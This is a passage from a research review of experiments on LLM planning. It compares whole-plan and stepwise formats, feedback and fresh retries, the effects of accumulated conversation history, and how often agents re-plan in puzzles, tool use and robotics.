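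Göbel and colleagues attribute the small gain to the simulator's feedback, which confirms that an action was legal and shows the result but doesn't indicate whether the action brought the model closer to the goal. They argue that a programmer's tools give more useful feedback because a failed test or a compiler error is an outside judgment of the work. They propose adding an estimate of the distance to the goal after every action, which would test this explanation directly.

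Outside judgment doesn't always help, though, even in programming. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) tested small code-writing models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and found that real error messages helped them no more than placebo messages did. Starting afresh worked best for the two smaller sizes and about as well as any alternative for the largest, and it took the least computation at every size. Models this small may be too weak to use an error message, so the result is weak evidence about larger ones.

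The two formats may also have nearly tied because the model could already recall many of the answers. Blocksworld is one of the most familiar planning problems in the literature. Where both formats succeeded, their plans were of similar length and often shorter than those of a conventional planner designed to shorten its solutions. Göbel and colleagues take this as a sign of recall from training data. Feedback after each move adds little when the model can recall a solution, so an unfamiliar domain would be a better test of it.

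### The 8-puzzle: better hints and a list of legal moves

Some feedback carries more information than a broken rule. Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, compared several kinds on the 8-puzzle, the 3×3 version of the 15-puzzle. Four models each wrote complete solutions to 50 puzzles. After a failure, a model got up to three more attempts, each starting from the last valid position that the previous attempt had reached. The researchers tried three kinds of retry:

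- Repeat: the model sees the position as if it were a new puzzle.
- Specific: the model also learns what went wrong, such as which tile it tried to move illegally.
- Suggestive: the model learns this and the length of the shortest solution from that position.

GPT-5-Thinking improved from 30% to 68% with suggestive feedback and worked examples of a search in the prompt. With chain-of-thought examples instead, its score fell as the feedback became more detailed. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini both peaked at 18% with the plain repeat. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, solved nothing under any condition.

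For Gemini and GPT-5-mini, another attempt helped at least as much as an explanation. But the repeat condition also saves the model's progress, so it isn't pure resampling. If a model writes 20 moves and the ninth is illegal, its next attempt starts from a correct drawing of the board after the first eight. In effect, this is stepwise interaction with large steps. A fourth condition that returned the model to the original position would have shown how much the saved progress helped.

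GPT-5-Thinking's 68% also depended on a hint giving the length of the shortest solution. A rule checker can't provide this hint, because a program has to solve the puzzle to find that length. Even with the hint, the model used about 75,000 tokens and 24 minutes per solved puzzle, and its solutions averaged 49 moves when 21 would have been enough.

The researchers then made the steps as small as possible. The program listed the legal moves, the model chose one, and the program updated the board and prompted the model again, up to 50 times. No model solved any puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every trial, which ended the attempt, and Gemini did so in 92% of trials. GPT-5-mini usually reached the limit. It made about 47 legal moves per puzzle, which brought the tiles only about six squares closer to their places in total.

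Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models can't plan well even when they don't have to work out which moves are legal. That may be true, but each request also showed only the current board and the previous move, so a model had no record of the positions it had already visited or of any plan it had made earlier. Meyerson and colleagues' model got through a million moves of the Tower of Hanoi with the same two pieces of information, but its prompt included a rule that determines the next move, and the 8-puzzle has no rule that simple.

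In other tests, a list of legal moves can help a lot. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) tested two small models on 50 text adventures, each with a two-step goal. A model wrote a plan of up to four commands and could revise it after a failure, with up to four calls in total. The table shows how many games each model solved with different messages about an illegal command.

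| Message after a failure | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The command is not allowed | 28% | 16% |
| Its place in the plan and its wording | 36% | 18% |
| The same, plus up to 12 allowed commands | 70–72% | 58% |

Telling the model where the error was barely helped, but listing the allowed commands more than doubled the scores. In a subset of 15 games, models that saw only the bare error message had no more successes with a limit of eight calls than with four.

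The two studies are consistent if feedback helps by supplying what the model lacks. In the text adventures, models failed mostly because they used commands the game didn't accept, and when the goal is only two steps away, a list of 12 commands comes close to giving the answer. In the 8-puzzle, there are at most four legal moves and the hard part is choosing among them, which a list of those moves doesn't make easier. Similarly, models that could undo moves in Spatial-Gym still had to find their own mistakes.

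### Separating feedback from retries and computation

*Seeing Is Not Planning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures all three on the same puzzles. It introduces Railbound-Bench, which is built from the rules of a railway puzzle game. The model sees a picture of a board and adds pieces of track, and a simulator moves all the cars at once. Every car has to reach the engine in the right order without crashing. If the layout fails, the model may submit another, up to five in total.

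The main experiment used GPT-6.1 Terra, an OpenAI reasoning model, on 180 puzzles, with three runs of each condition. The model's first answers solved 22.8%. The researchers then continued from those same answers with different kinds of feedback, so any difference between conditions arose after the first failure.

| What the model gets after a failure | Solved within five answers |
|---|---|
| A fresh start with no history | 36.5% |
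| A message that the layout failed | 36.1% |
| The type of error and the cells involved | 35.4% |
| Up to three pictures of the run before the failure | 39.6% |

Fresh retries alone raised the score by 13.7 points. Adding pictures of the failure raised it by another 3.1 points, which could be due to chance. Telling the model what the error was and where it occurred, as *Pencil Puzzle Bench* does, added nothing.

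Even that small advantage disappeared when Li and colleagues gave each method the same amount of computation. A fresh retry uses less computation because the model doesn't have to read its earlier answers and the pictures, so it can make more attempts within the same limit. With 40,000 tokens per puzzle, fresh retries solved 40.6% of puzzles and picture feedback solved 39.1%. For this model and task, nearly all of the improvement came from trying again.

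Resampling has its limits here too. If every puzzle had a 22.8% chance of success per attempt, five attempts would solve 73% of them, twice the actual figure. The shortfall means that the model solves some puzzles nearly every time and others almost never. More attempts help little with the second group, which is where good feedback should help most.

With picture feedback, the model's first revisions removed the fault it had seen in 175 of 417 failed layouts, compared with 70 for fresh retries. But only 43 of those 175 revisions solved the puzzle. The other 132 failed in some other way, because all the cars share the same track and a piece that saves one car can derail or delay another.

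This result may not carry over to stronger models. On a harder set of 200 puzzles, GPT-6.1 Sol fixed 42% of its initial failures after picture feedback, while GPT-6.1 Terra fixed 5%. Li and colleagues didn't give Sol fresh retries, so some of its success may have come from extra attempts. Still, a model that can work out why a crash happened should gain more from seeing the crash than a model that can't.

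Models clearly did better with feedback than with fresh attempts on a task that involves chance. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026) had models write lists of rules for steering an agent through grids where a move sometimes slips sideways and an obstacle patrols the cells. A verifier calculated the probability that the agent would reach its goals and avoid a collision. It also reported where a rule list was most likely to fail, which rule was responsible and how risky each move was.

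On randomly generated grids, rule lists revised with this feedback met all the requirements in 91.3% of test cases. Independent restarts reached 77.0% with about the same number of calls, barely more than the 76.2% for a single answer. The verifier's message helped because the model would have struggled to calculate those probabilities itself. Arya and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on tasks without chance, where restarts did about as well as feedback.

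The detail of the message also mattered in *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026), a study of planning for systems that combine software with physical equipment. Full feedback gave success rates of 76% to 88% for three models. A version that only notified the model of an error had the second-lowest success rate of the four compared. In Railbound-Bench, by contrast, the bare message did no worse than the one that named the error. Whether a detailed message helps evidently depends on whether the model can use it to improve its plan.

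None of these revision studies tests going one move at a time. In Railbound-Bench the model has to finish its layout before any car moves, so a stepwise version would be a different game. A model that can check a half-finished board might catch a bad move before building on it, which would make feedback more useful to it than to a model revising a finished plan. This could partly explain GPT-5.2's large gain on *Pencil Puzzle Bench*.

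Testing this would take four conditions with the same model, puzzles and token budget:

1. whole plans with fresh retries
2. whole plans with the verifier's messages
3. single moves with only the new state
4. single moves with the verifier's messages

Comparing the first two conditions measures the value of feedback on a finished plan, and comparing the last two measures its value during play. Comparing the second with the fourth isolates the effect of going one move at a time. Li and colleagues ran the first two conditions with equal numbers of tokens, and Göbel and colleagues ran versions of the first and third with equal time. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* already has a checker that works on half-finished boards, so researchers could use it to run all four conditions.

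## Experiments on what a growing history does to the next step

Before each move, a model working step by step usually reads everything that has happened so far, including its own mistakes. If it fails late in a run, the cause could be the length of the input, the mistakes in it or a harder position. These causes can't be separated by scores alone, because longer inputs, more mistakes and harder positions tend to occur together. To separate them, researchers have edited the history while leaving the next step unchanged.

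### A running sum with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning and no outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary pairing 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model receives one or more of the words, looks up their numbers, adds them to a running total and replies with the new total. Suppose "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31 and "doubt" is −64. If the words arrive one per turn in that order, the correct replies are 88, 57 and −7.

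The words tell the model what to do at each step, so they serve as the plan, and any failure is in carrying it out. The number of turns and the number of words per turn can vary independently. A hundred turns of one word and one turn of a hundred words require the same additions, but the model does them step by step in the first case and in a single response in the second.

The experiments measured task accuracy, which is the share of runs with no mistake so far, and turn accuracy, which is based only on whether the model added the right amount to its previous total. A mistake at turn 3 therefore doesn't make turn 4 wrong under turn accuracy. If the error rate per turn were fixed, task accuracy would fall as mistakes accumulated, but turn accuracy would stay level.

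Turn accuracy fell too. The researchers tested Qwen3 models from Alibaba and Gemma3 models from Google, ranging from 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models handled one word per turn and did not write out their reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family got the first turn right nearly every time. Yet the task accuracy of Qwen3-32B, the best of them, dropped below 50% within 15 turns. The horizon formula gives about 69 turns for a model with a constant turn accuracy of 99%.

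Over many turns, the models were almost perfect when they only looked up words or only added pairs of numbers. They slowly got worse at keeping a running total of numbers they received directly, and did worse still when they also had to look the numbers up. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that Qwen3 models of the same sizes could keep a written counter that goes up by one each turn. A long conversation therefore doesn't make models worse at every kind of step, and the amount of work in each turn matters.

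### Separating length from earlier mistakes

To find out why turn accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format. They set the share of wrong replies and measured accuracy at turn 100. If accuracy is lower than at turn 1 even after a flawless history, the length of the input caused the drop. Adding mistakes barely changes the length, so any further drop comes from the mistakes themselves, an effect called self-conditioning.

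Both effects appeared. With an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, but accuracy at that turn improved with size. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect. Even these models became less accurate when the researchers put mistakes into the history. Larger size largely solved the problem of length, at least up to 100 turns, but not self-conditioning.

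Sinha and colleagues suggest that both self-conditioning and a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt come from predicting the most likely continuation of a text. After a page of wrong sums, that continuation may be another wrong sum. Sometimes the model copies an earlier mistake. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), which tested seven open-weight models on multiple-choice questions, more than 75% of the wrong choices repeated a mistake already in the conversation. Copying can't explain most of the errors in the running sum, though, because nearly every turn needs a new number.

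With reasoning mode on, the Qwen3 models did not self-condition, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest one possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting the answer right, not for continuing a text plausibly. Another is that the program deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the reasoning starts afresh each turn. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers, which suggests that they added up all the words again. This is hard to reconcile with the definition of turn accuracy, which would count a correct total as a mistake if it followed a wrong one.

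Weaker forms of reasoning helped less. Gemma3 models still self-conditioned with chain-of-thought prompting. If their earlier replies contained no reasoning, they stopped reasoning, even though the prompt asked for it. Telling models to recheck the previous total before adding to it helped Gemma3 at first, but the extra text soon filled the context window. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and often made mistakes while rechecking.

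Reasoning doesn't protect every model on every task either. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave models a wrong draft solution to the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, did much worse with the draft than without it, even when it had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. Nvidia's Nemotron models partly recovered in those cases and sometimes did better than without a draft.

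This affects how much undoing moves helps. The recovery formula assumed that a model that takes back a mistake is as accurate on its next try as on its first. But a move taken off the board stays in the history, where it can make the next try less accurate.

### A sliding window

The simplest remedy is to show the model only its last few turns. Sinha and colleagues tried this with Gemma3 12B and found that the model kept its total correct for longer when the window was shorter. The window limits how many past mistakes the model sees, but it doesn't correct a wrong total that is still in view.

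Dropping old turns is safe here because the model can work out the answer from the latest total, the dictionary and the new word. The total contains everything that matters about the earlier turns, which makes the process Markovian. The Tower of Hanoi is also Markovian, but a game in which the player reads a door code on turn 3 and needs it on turn 30 isn't, unless the code stays on the screen.

The researchers also tried voting, generating several answers per turn and choosing the most common one. It barely helped Gemma3 12B, whereas it enabled gpt-4.1-mini to complete a million moves of the Tower of Hanoi. One likely reason for the difference is that each Hanoi prompt included only the previous move from the history. Votes based on the same flawed history are likely to share the same errors.

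### How many steps fit in one response

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six, while reasoning models did far better.

| Model | Steps in one response |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

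Assuming its errors were independent, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 10,000 additions. These models date from 2025, so current ones can probably go further. A neural network could in principle learn to add a list of numbers all at once, so the researchers repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications. No model could multiply even two matrices without reasoning, and reasoning again made much longer chains possible.

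Comparing GPT-5's 2,176 steps with Qwen3-32B's 15 turns doesn't show that one response is the better format, because only GPT-5 could reason. An appendix has a fairer comparison, in which the same model performs a fixed number of additions in groups of different sizes. Qwen3-32B did worse and used more tokens when it had many turns with few words in each. Gemma3 12B did best with very small or very large groups and badly with medium ones. The better format therefore depends on the model, even when the task has no legal-move lists, undo options or feedback to complicate the comparison.

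### Weaker evidence from agents and puzzles

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks, using failed runs that other researchers had already annotated rather than running new tests. They searched these runs for agents that kept repeating or building on earlier mistakes. They estimate that about 48% of the failures on ALFWorld, the text game of household tasks, resembled self-conditioning. The figure was 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 20% on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants.

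Nobody edited the history in those runs, so we can't tell from the percentages whether the history caused the failures. Models also repeat mistakes for other reasons. In ING-VP, Claude walked into the same wall dozens of times with no history in its prompt.

*PuzzlePlex* removed the history, which greatly raised GPT-4.1's score on TidyTower but not on SudoKill, a two-player form of Sudoku. In TidyTower, the player turns the cubes in a stack until they all show the same colour at the front. The reasoning model o4-mini also improved, from 0.00 with the history to 1.00 without it, at both levels of difficulty. *PuzzlePlex* suggests that earlier reasoning may mislead the model.

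That explanation is doubtful, because the benchmark's statistics list TidyTower as a one-turn game, which has no earlier turns to remove. The version without history may have asked for one move at a time and shown the updated tower after each. If so, the gain came from switching to the stepwise format. SudoKill games averaged only about three turns per player, so little history could build up, and neither puzzle is a good test of context accumulation.

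### One instruction spread over several turns

A larger experiment varied when the model received its information. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) took 600 complete instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying databases and solving word problems, and split each into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. The researchers ran 15 models ten times on each instruction, producing more than 200,000 conversations.

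In one of the word problems, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour while two melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to reach 60. The correct answer is five hours. The split version mentions the melting last, so a model that answers before then will probably say three hours and have to abandon that answer once the last piece arrives.

Scores fell by 39% on average when models received an instruction in pieces, one at a time. In a control that listed all the pieces in a single message, models scored 95.1% as well as with the original instruction, so the rewording explains little of the loss. When the pieces came one at a time, the best runs were only somewhat worse than with the original instruction, but the gap between a model's best and worst runs on the same instruction more than doubled. Models tended to answer too early, guess at missing details and then rely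 on those guesses.

The table shows the average scores of two models on four of the tasks, including two attempts at a remedy.

| How the model got the instruction | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All pieces in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per turn, with earlier pieces repeated each time | 65.3 | 61.8 |
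| One piece per turn, then all pieces again at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |

In the last row, the final message gives the model the same information as the single message in the second row. The main difference is the preceding conversation, which lowers the score by 14 points for GPT-4o and 18 for GPT-4o mini. These gaps are the study's best evidence that a bad history lowers performance even when the model has all the facts.

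The 39% drop applies better to tasks that reveal facts gradually, where a model may commit itself too soon, than to fully visible puzzles, where the first message contains everything and the model has no missing facts to guess. It is therefore not an estimate of how much stepwise planning lowers performance. Premature guessing may also explain why the two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others, although reasoning prevented self-conditioning in the running sum. The reasoning models' replies were a third longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

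### Removing the model's own replies

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and directly tested how much of the loss comes from the model's own replies. All five models still did worse when the information came in pieces, with losses ranging from 0.137 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.224 for Qwen3-14B on a scale from 0 to 1.

They then replayed 2,973 of the conversations, keeping the user messages but replacing each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577, but it rose by 0.223 on tasks that require calls to software functions and fell by 0.133 on programming tasks. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.149 lower overall, while the other four models scored higher.

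The content of the replies evidently mattered more than their length. On 264 conversations, replacing the original reply with the single word "Acknowledged" raised scores by 0.069. Repeating the word to match the original reply's word count raised them by 0.068, so shorter input doesn't explain the gains.

Among tasks scored as pass or fail, removing the earlier replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these results would have changed anyway, because models can answer identical input differently. To measure this, Li and colleagues replayed 40 Qwen3-14B conversations with the history intact. Removing the replies still gave much higher scores than the replay, but the typical benefit is smaller because the study chose conversations that had gone badly. The losses in programming may have occurred because the removed replies contained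 code that the model would have built on.

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) studied real chats instead of split instructions. Four models, including GPT-5.2, answered with the full history or reduced versions of it, and GPT-5 judged the answers. Answers were often as good with only the latest exchange as with the full history. Removing only the model's earlier replies lowered quality modestly, and removing the whole history lowered it a lot.

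They also looked for errors and habits that GPT-5.2 had carried over from its earlier replies, and found them in about 14% of its turns. When they replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, these errors and habits disappeared in all 96 cases they retested. This is less informative than it sounds, since a model can't carry over code from a reply it no longer sees. Chats also depend less on their history than most agent tasks do. More than a third of the users' follow-up messages made sense on their own, whereas a move in a puzzle always depends on the moves before it.

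### When the mistake is still in the world

In the running sum, the total exists only in the history, so correcting the history also corrects the state. In a real environment, the history and the state can differ. If a program deletes a bad move from the record of a Tower of Hanoi game, the disk is still on the wrong peg. The next board would show this, but an agent working with a calendar or a database sees only the entries it looks up.

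Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested such cases with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They collected 319 half-finished tasks in which another model had entered a wrong value in a grid, such as a weekly plan. They restored each task exactly, changed only the record of what had happened, and let one of the two models continue. The score is the share of the next two or three unfinished entries that ended up correct. These entries usually included the one with the wrong value.

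| Change to the record | Entries correct |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| The bad action rewritten as if the agent had entered the right value | 44% |
| A note with no useful information | 51% |
| A note that names the mistake and gives the right value | 66% |

The rewritten action lowered the score and the helpful note raised it, even though both contain the right value. The rewritten action may have lowered the score because it shows the right value as already in place, which makes the model less likely to enter it again. The note also differs from the rewritten action in other ways, such as its position and apparent author, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of telling the truth. Most runs also reached the 24-step limit, and more might have succeeded with a higher one.

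A second test changed the environment as well as the record. After an agent wrote to a database, the researchers set the database to its state before or after the write and told the next model that the write had either succeeded or failed. When the write was missing, a false report of success cut the share of completed tasks from 45% to 28%. When the write was present, a true report of success raised the share from 38% to 49%.

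The original runs also show why a message that an action went through is weak feedback. The environment's confirmation meant only that the agent had entered a value, not that the value was right. Of the 1,074 grid tasks the agents declared finished, 393 contained a wrong value that the environment had confirmed.

### What to keep in the input

Some tasks can't be done well without a record of the past. *PuzzlePlex* includes a game called MaxTarget, in which the player knows what coins the bags contain but not which bag is which. Suppose one bag has coins worth 1 and 2, the other has coins worth 3 and 4, and the player may draw two coins. A player who remembers the first coin draws again from the same bag if it was a 3 or 4 and switches if it was a 1 or 2, for an average total of 6. A player who forgets the first coin averages 5, whether they switch bags or not. In ExclusivityProbes, another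 game, the player searches for hidden particles by asking about one position at a time. Without a record of the answers, the player may ask about the same position forever.

Memory can help even when the whole board is visible. In the 8-puzzle, models given only the board and the previous move kept returning to earlier positions. A record of visited positions would at least have made the loops detectable.

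The total number of input tokens also depends on how much of the history each prompt includes. Suppose a puzzle has 500 tokens of rules, 100 for each new board and 50 for each reply. With the full history, the input at turn t has 500 + 100t + 50(t − 1) tokens, which adds up to 802,500 over 100 turns. The table compares this with three shorter inputs, each with the rules and the current board.

| What the model sees | Tokens read over 100 turns | Main weakness |
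|---|---|---|
| Full history | 802,500 | Contains every earlier mistake |
| Last five turns | 132,750 | Loses older facts |
| A 200-token summary | 79,800 | May omit or misstate a fact |
| Current state only | 60,000 | Keeps no plan and no record of failed moves |

Doubling the number of turns doubles the total number of tokens when each prompt includes only the current state, but nearly quadruples it, to about 3.1 million, when each prompt includes the full history. If every reply also left 1,000 tokens of reasoning in the history, 100 turns would require about 5.8 million tokens. Many providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed, so the difference in price is smaller than the difference in tokens.

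A summary seems the best compromise. In chats, Huang and colleagues found that replacing each of the model's replies with one sentence often gave better answers than keeping the replies in full. But writing summaries takes extra tokens, about 20,000 in the example if the model rewrites its summary every turn. Summaries also may not help every model. In *MIRAGE* (2026), which tests whether assistants can find earlier evidence in a long conversation, two small Qwen3 models did badly deep into the conversation and partly recovered after the system condensed it. A larger one kept getting worse after the condensing, and GPT-5 was nearly stable throughout.

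In a puzzle with exact rules, a program can record the positions already visited and the moves that failed from each. The model then gets the useful part of the history without its own faulty reasoning. None of these studies compared such a record with the full history on the same puzzles. That comparison would show whether models that loop need the full history or only the record.

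## Experiments on how often to re-plan in tool use, robotics and unfamiliar games

One-response planning and stepwise interaction are the ends of a scale. A model can write one plan and never revise it, revise it when an action fails, revise it every k actions, or make a new decision after every action. The table applies each setting to a task of 100 actions in which three fail, not counting any extra actions for repairs.

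| When the model re-plans | Requests | When it learns of an unexpected result |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | After the run, if at all |
| When an action fails | 4 | At once if the environment reports a failure, otherwise after the run |
| Every ten actions | 10 | Within ten actions |
| After every action | 100 | At once |

Wang and colleagues' review of robotics found that most systems re-plan either after every action or only after a failure, and that their designers don't justify the choice. Experiments that vary how often a system re-plans, while keeping the model and tasks the same, can show whether this choice matters.

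### Tool use: a whole plan with repairs, or one call at a time

A tool call is a request from the model to a program, such as a database or a search engine. To answer "Which company has more employees: Google or the parent company of Instagram?", a model might look up Google, look up Instagram, follow the link to its parent company and compare the two. It can write all four calls in advance without knowing who owns Instagram, because a later call can use a placeholder for the result of an earlier one. A fixed plan can work with missing facts unless the choice of the next action depends on them, as it does when an obstacle is hidden on either the left or the right.

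Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, compared two settings for how often the model re-plans. In the full-horizon condition, the model wrote every call at once and re-planned only if a call returned no valid result. In the single-step condition, it made one call and saw the result before making the next. Both conditions used the same tools and worked examples and allowed up to 30 calls and eight retries.

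Four of the datasets (KQA Pro, GrailQA, WebQSP and GraphQ) contain questions about structured databases. The fifth combines up to five HotpotQA questions into one task and requires searching Wikipedia. Each model answered all of the roughly 3,000 questions three times in each condition. The table gives accuracy in percent, first for writing the whole plan at once, then for choosing one call at a time. The last column shows how many times more input tokens the single-step condition used across the four models.

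| Dataset | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B | Gemini 3 Flash | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro | 80.4 / 80.6 | 90.1 / 91.2 | 83.4 / 84.8 | 90.8 / 87.0 | 2.7–4.7× |
| GrailQA | 72.5 / 72.6 | 80.4 / 78.2 | 72.2 / 74.0 | 84.5 / 69.1 | 1.6–3.6× |
| WebQSP | 75.1 / 72.9 | 77.1 / 75.9 | 78.0 / 78.4 | 81.5 / 79.9 | 3.1–3.7× |
| GraphQ | 53.5 / 54.0 | 70.4 / 70.2 | 62.0 / 59.4 | 74.9 / 57.7 | 1.3–3.5× |
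| HotpotQA | 57.2 / 60.4 | 60.5 / 59.3 | 51.7 / 61.5 | 54.5 / 51.9 | 1.4–1.9× |

In 17 of the 20 comparisons, the two conditions are within four points of each other. Across all 20, generating the whole plan scored higher in 11 and generating one call at a time scored higher in nine. Going step by step uses more input because every request repeats the tool descriptions. KQA Pro has the highest ratio because it has 27 tools.

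GPT-5-mini wrote 1.4 to 2.2 times as many output tokens when it went step by step, because it reasoned before every call. The other three models wrote fewer. Otani and colleagues say whole plans saved output tokens for both reasoning models, but by their own figures Gemini wrote more with whole plans. Whole plans still used fewer tokens overall, because input tokens far outnumbered output tokens.

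If errors compound along a chain of calls, feedback after each call should help most on long chains. Otani and colleagues tested this by measuring each question's depth, which is the length of the longest chain of calls in which each call needs the previous one's result. Accuracy fell with depth in both conditions, usually by about the same amount, but GPT-4.1-mini on KQA Pro lost more accuracy with depth when it went step by step.

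They also made the tools harder to use. The database tools required exact names, so a request for "employees" could fail if the field was named "employee_counts", and the search tool returned only its top document. Accuracy usually dropped by similar amounts in the two conditions. Gemini was again the exception. Its accuracy on HotpotQA fell by 19.0 points when it planned step by step and by 6.5 points when it wrote whole plans.

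One reason may be that Gemini tended to repeat a failed call word for word. In the single-step condition it did so on 29% of GrailQA questions and 36% of GraphQ questions, compared with 2% or less when it wrote whole plans. Otani and colleagues suggest that a model is more likely to rethink its strategy when it has to rewrite the rest of the plan, and more likely to try the same call again when asked for only one. But repetition can't fully explain Gemini's losses, because Gemini repeated calls on 46% of the HotpotQA tasks and lost only 2.6 points there.

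Otani and colleagues conclude that going step by step gives no consistent advantage. That is fair for the four database datasets, but on HotpotQA their regression shows that it has a statistically significant advantage with Qwen3-235B and GPT-4.1-mini. A likely cause is that a search can return a wrong answer that looks valid. The full-horizon program re-plans only when a call returns nothing usable, so it continues with the wrong answer, whereas a model that reads every result may detect the error. Re-planning on failure works only if the environment can detect failures, and in the study by Pakhomov and colleagues the environment often confirmed wrong entries.

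*m&m's* had found a clearer advantage for whole plans two years earlier. Each of its 882 test tasks needs one to three tools. For example, a task might involve identifying a garment in a photo and then looking it up in Wikipedia. All ten models chose the right tools more often when they wrote the whole plan at once. The gap was 21.8 points for GPT-3.5 and smaller for stronger models such as GPT-4.

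Much of that gap seems to come from models stopping too soon. When the environment reported that a step had succeeded, models working step by step tended to end the task, even if part of the request remained. Reminding them of the original request might fix this. The score also measures agreement with a reference list of tools, not whether the user got a correct result.

### Plans that agents write and then don't follow

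An agent that acts one step at a time can still write a plan first. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested whether it then sticks to the plan. They used three models on household tasks (ALFWorld), websites (Mind2Web and WebArena) and software repairs (SWE-bench Verified), under three conditions:

- **No plan:** the model acts one step at a time in the style of ReAct.
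- **Plan as text:** the model chooses a type of plan and writes it out, then acts in the same way with the plan in its input.
- **Enforced plan:** the model chooses a type of plan, and a program built for that type controls how the model carries it out.

In the plan-as-text condition, a verifier checked whether the agent completed all the declared steps in order, with other actions allowed in between. Agents did so in only 12% to 45% of runs on ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench, depending on the model, and in 42% to 68% on WebArena. They followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they completed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of plans with six or seven.

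Some of these departures were probably sensible. Suppose the plan is to look for a mug in the drawer, then on the shelf, then on the table. An agent that finds it in the drawer should skip the shelf and the table, but the verifier would count that as a broken plan. The measure is also noisy. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the verifier scored 0.31 and 0.34 against two human annotators, who scored 0.35 against each other.

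Writing a plan first had little effect on success. DeepSeek-V4 rose from 44.0% to 48.0% on ALFWorld, and all three models did slightly worse on Mind2Web. One would expect this if agents don't follow their plans.

The enforced plans test re-planning directly, because one type is never revised and another is revised after every step. The table gives the percentage of successes when Oota and colleagues imposed each type on every task, with the fixed plan first and the revised plan second.

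| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 55.6 / 63.3 | 55.0 / 66.2 | 51.5 / 55.0 |
| Mind2Web | 4.8 / 5.3 | 3.6 / 3.2 | 14.7 / 11.4 |
| SWE-bench | 37.2 / 39.5 | 30.3 / 23.9 | 24.7 / 17.0 |
| WebArena | 37.2 / 38.9 | 36.4 / 31.5 | 29.0 / 36.4 |

Revising the plan did better than keeping it fixed in seven of the 12 cases. It helped all three models on ALFWorld, where an agent has to open cupboards and drawers to see what is inside. On SWE-bench, it lowered Qwen's and Gemma's scores by six to eight points. These plans had only a handful of steps, and a five-step plan for a software repair can't specify every edit. Even with a fixed plan, the agent presumably made many choices as it went, so the comparison is more about revising an outline than a list of moves.

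In the study's headline result, DeepSeek-V4's score on ALFWorld rose from 48% to 92%. The 92% comes from a type of plan called search, in which the model writes several plans, carries out each one separately and lets a judge pick the best run. Extra attempts therefore explain part of the gain, but not all of it, because three attempts without a plan, with the same judge, still trailed search by 12 to 38 points on ALFWorld.

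### Robots that drop things

A robot's planner gets more information from feedback than a puzzle solver does. A gripper may close a centimetre short, or an object may slip or roll, and a model can't predict from the first image which of these will happen. Suppose each grasp succeeds 70% of the time and the robot has to move three objects. A plan with one grasp per object succeeds 0.7³, or 34%, of the time. If the robot can see a miss and try once more, it moves each object successfully 91% of the time and completes the whole task 75% of the time, even though the model's reasoning is the same.

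Wang and colleagues compared four planners in simulation that differed in how often they re-planned. A robot arm had to pick up and sort objects, for example putting fruit on a plate and everything else in a basket, while following rules about the order. The open-loop planner never revised its plan. The other three revised it when an action failed, and also after a set number of actions (the full length of the task, half of it, or two). Three models tried four scenes, making 12 combinations, from 50 random starting positions each. Only the robot could move objects, because objects that moved on their own would have favoured frequent re-planning.

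In all 12 combinations, the planner that revised its plan only on failure or after the full task length got all the objects into position more often than the open-loop planner, by 21.7% on average. It was no better at obeying the rules about order. A collision signals to the model that a position was wrong, but a robot can move objects in the wrong order without any action failing.

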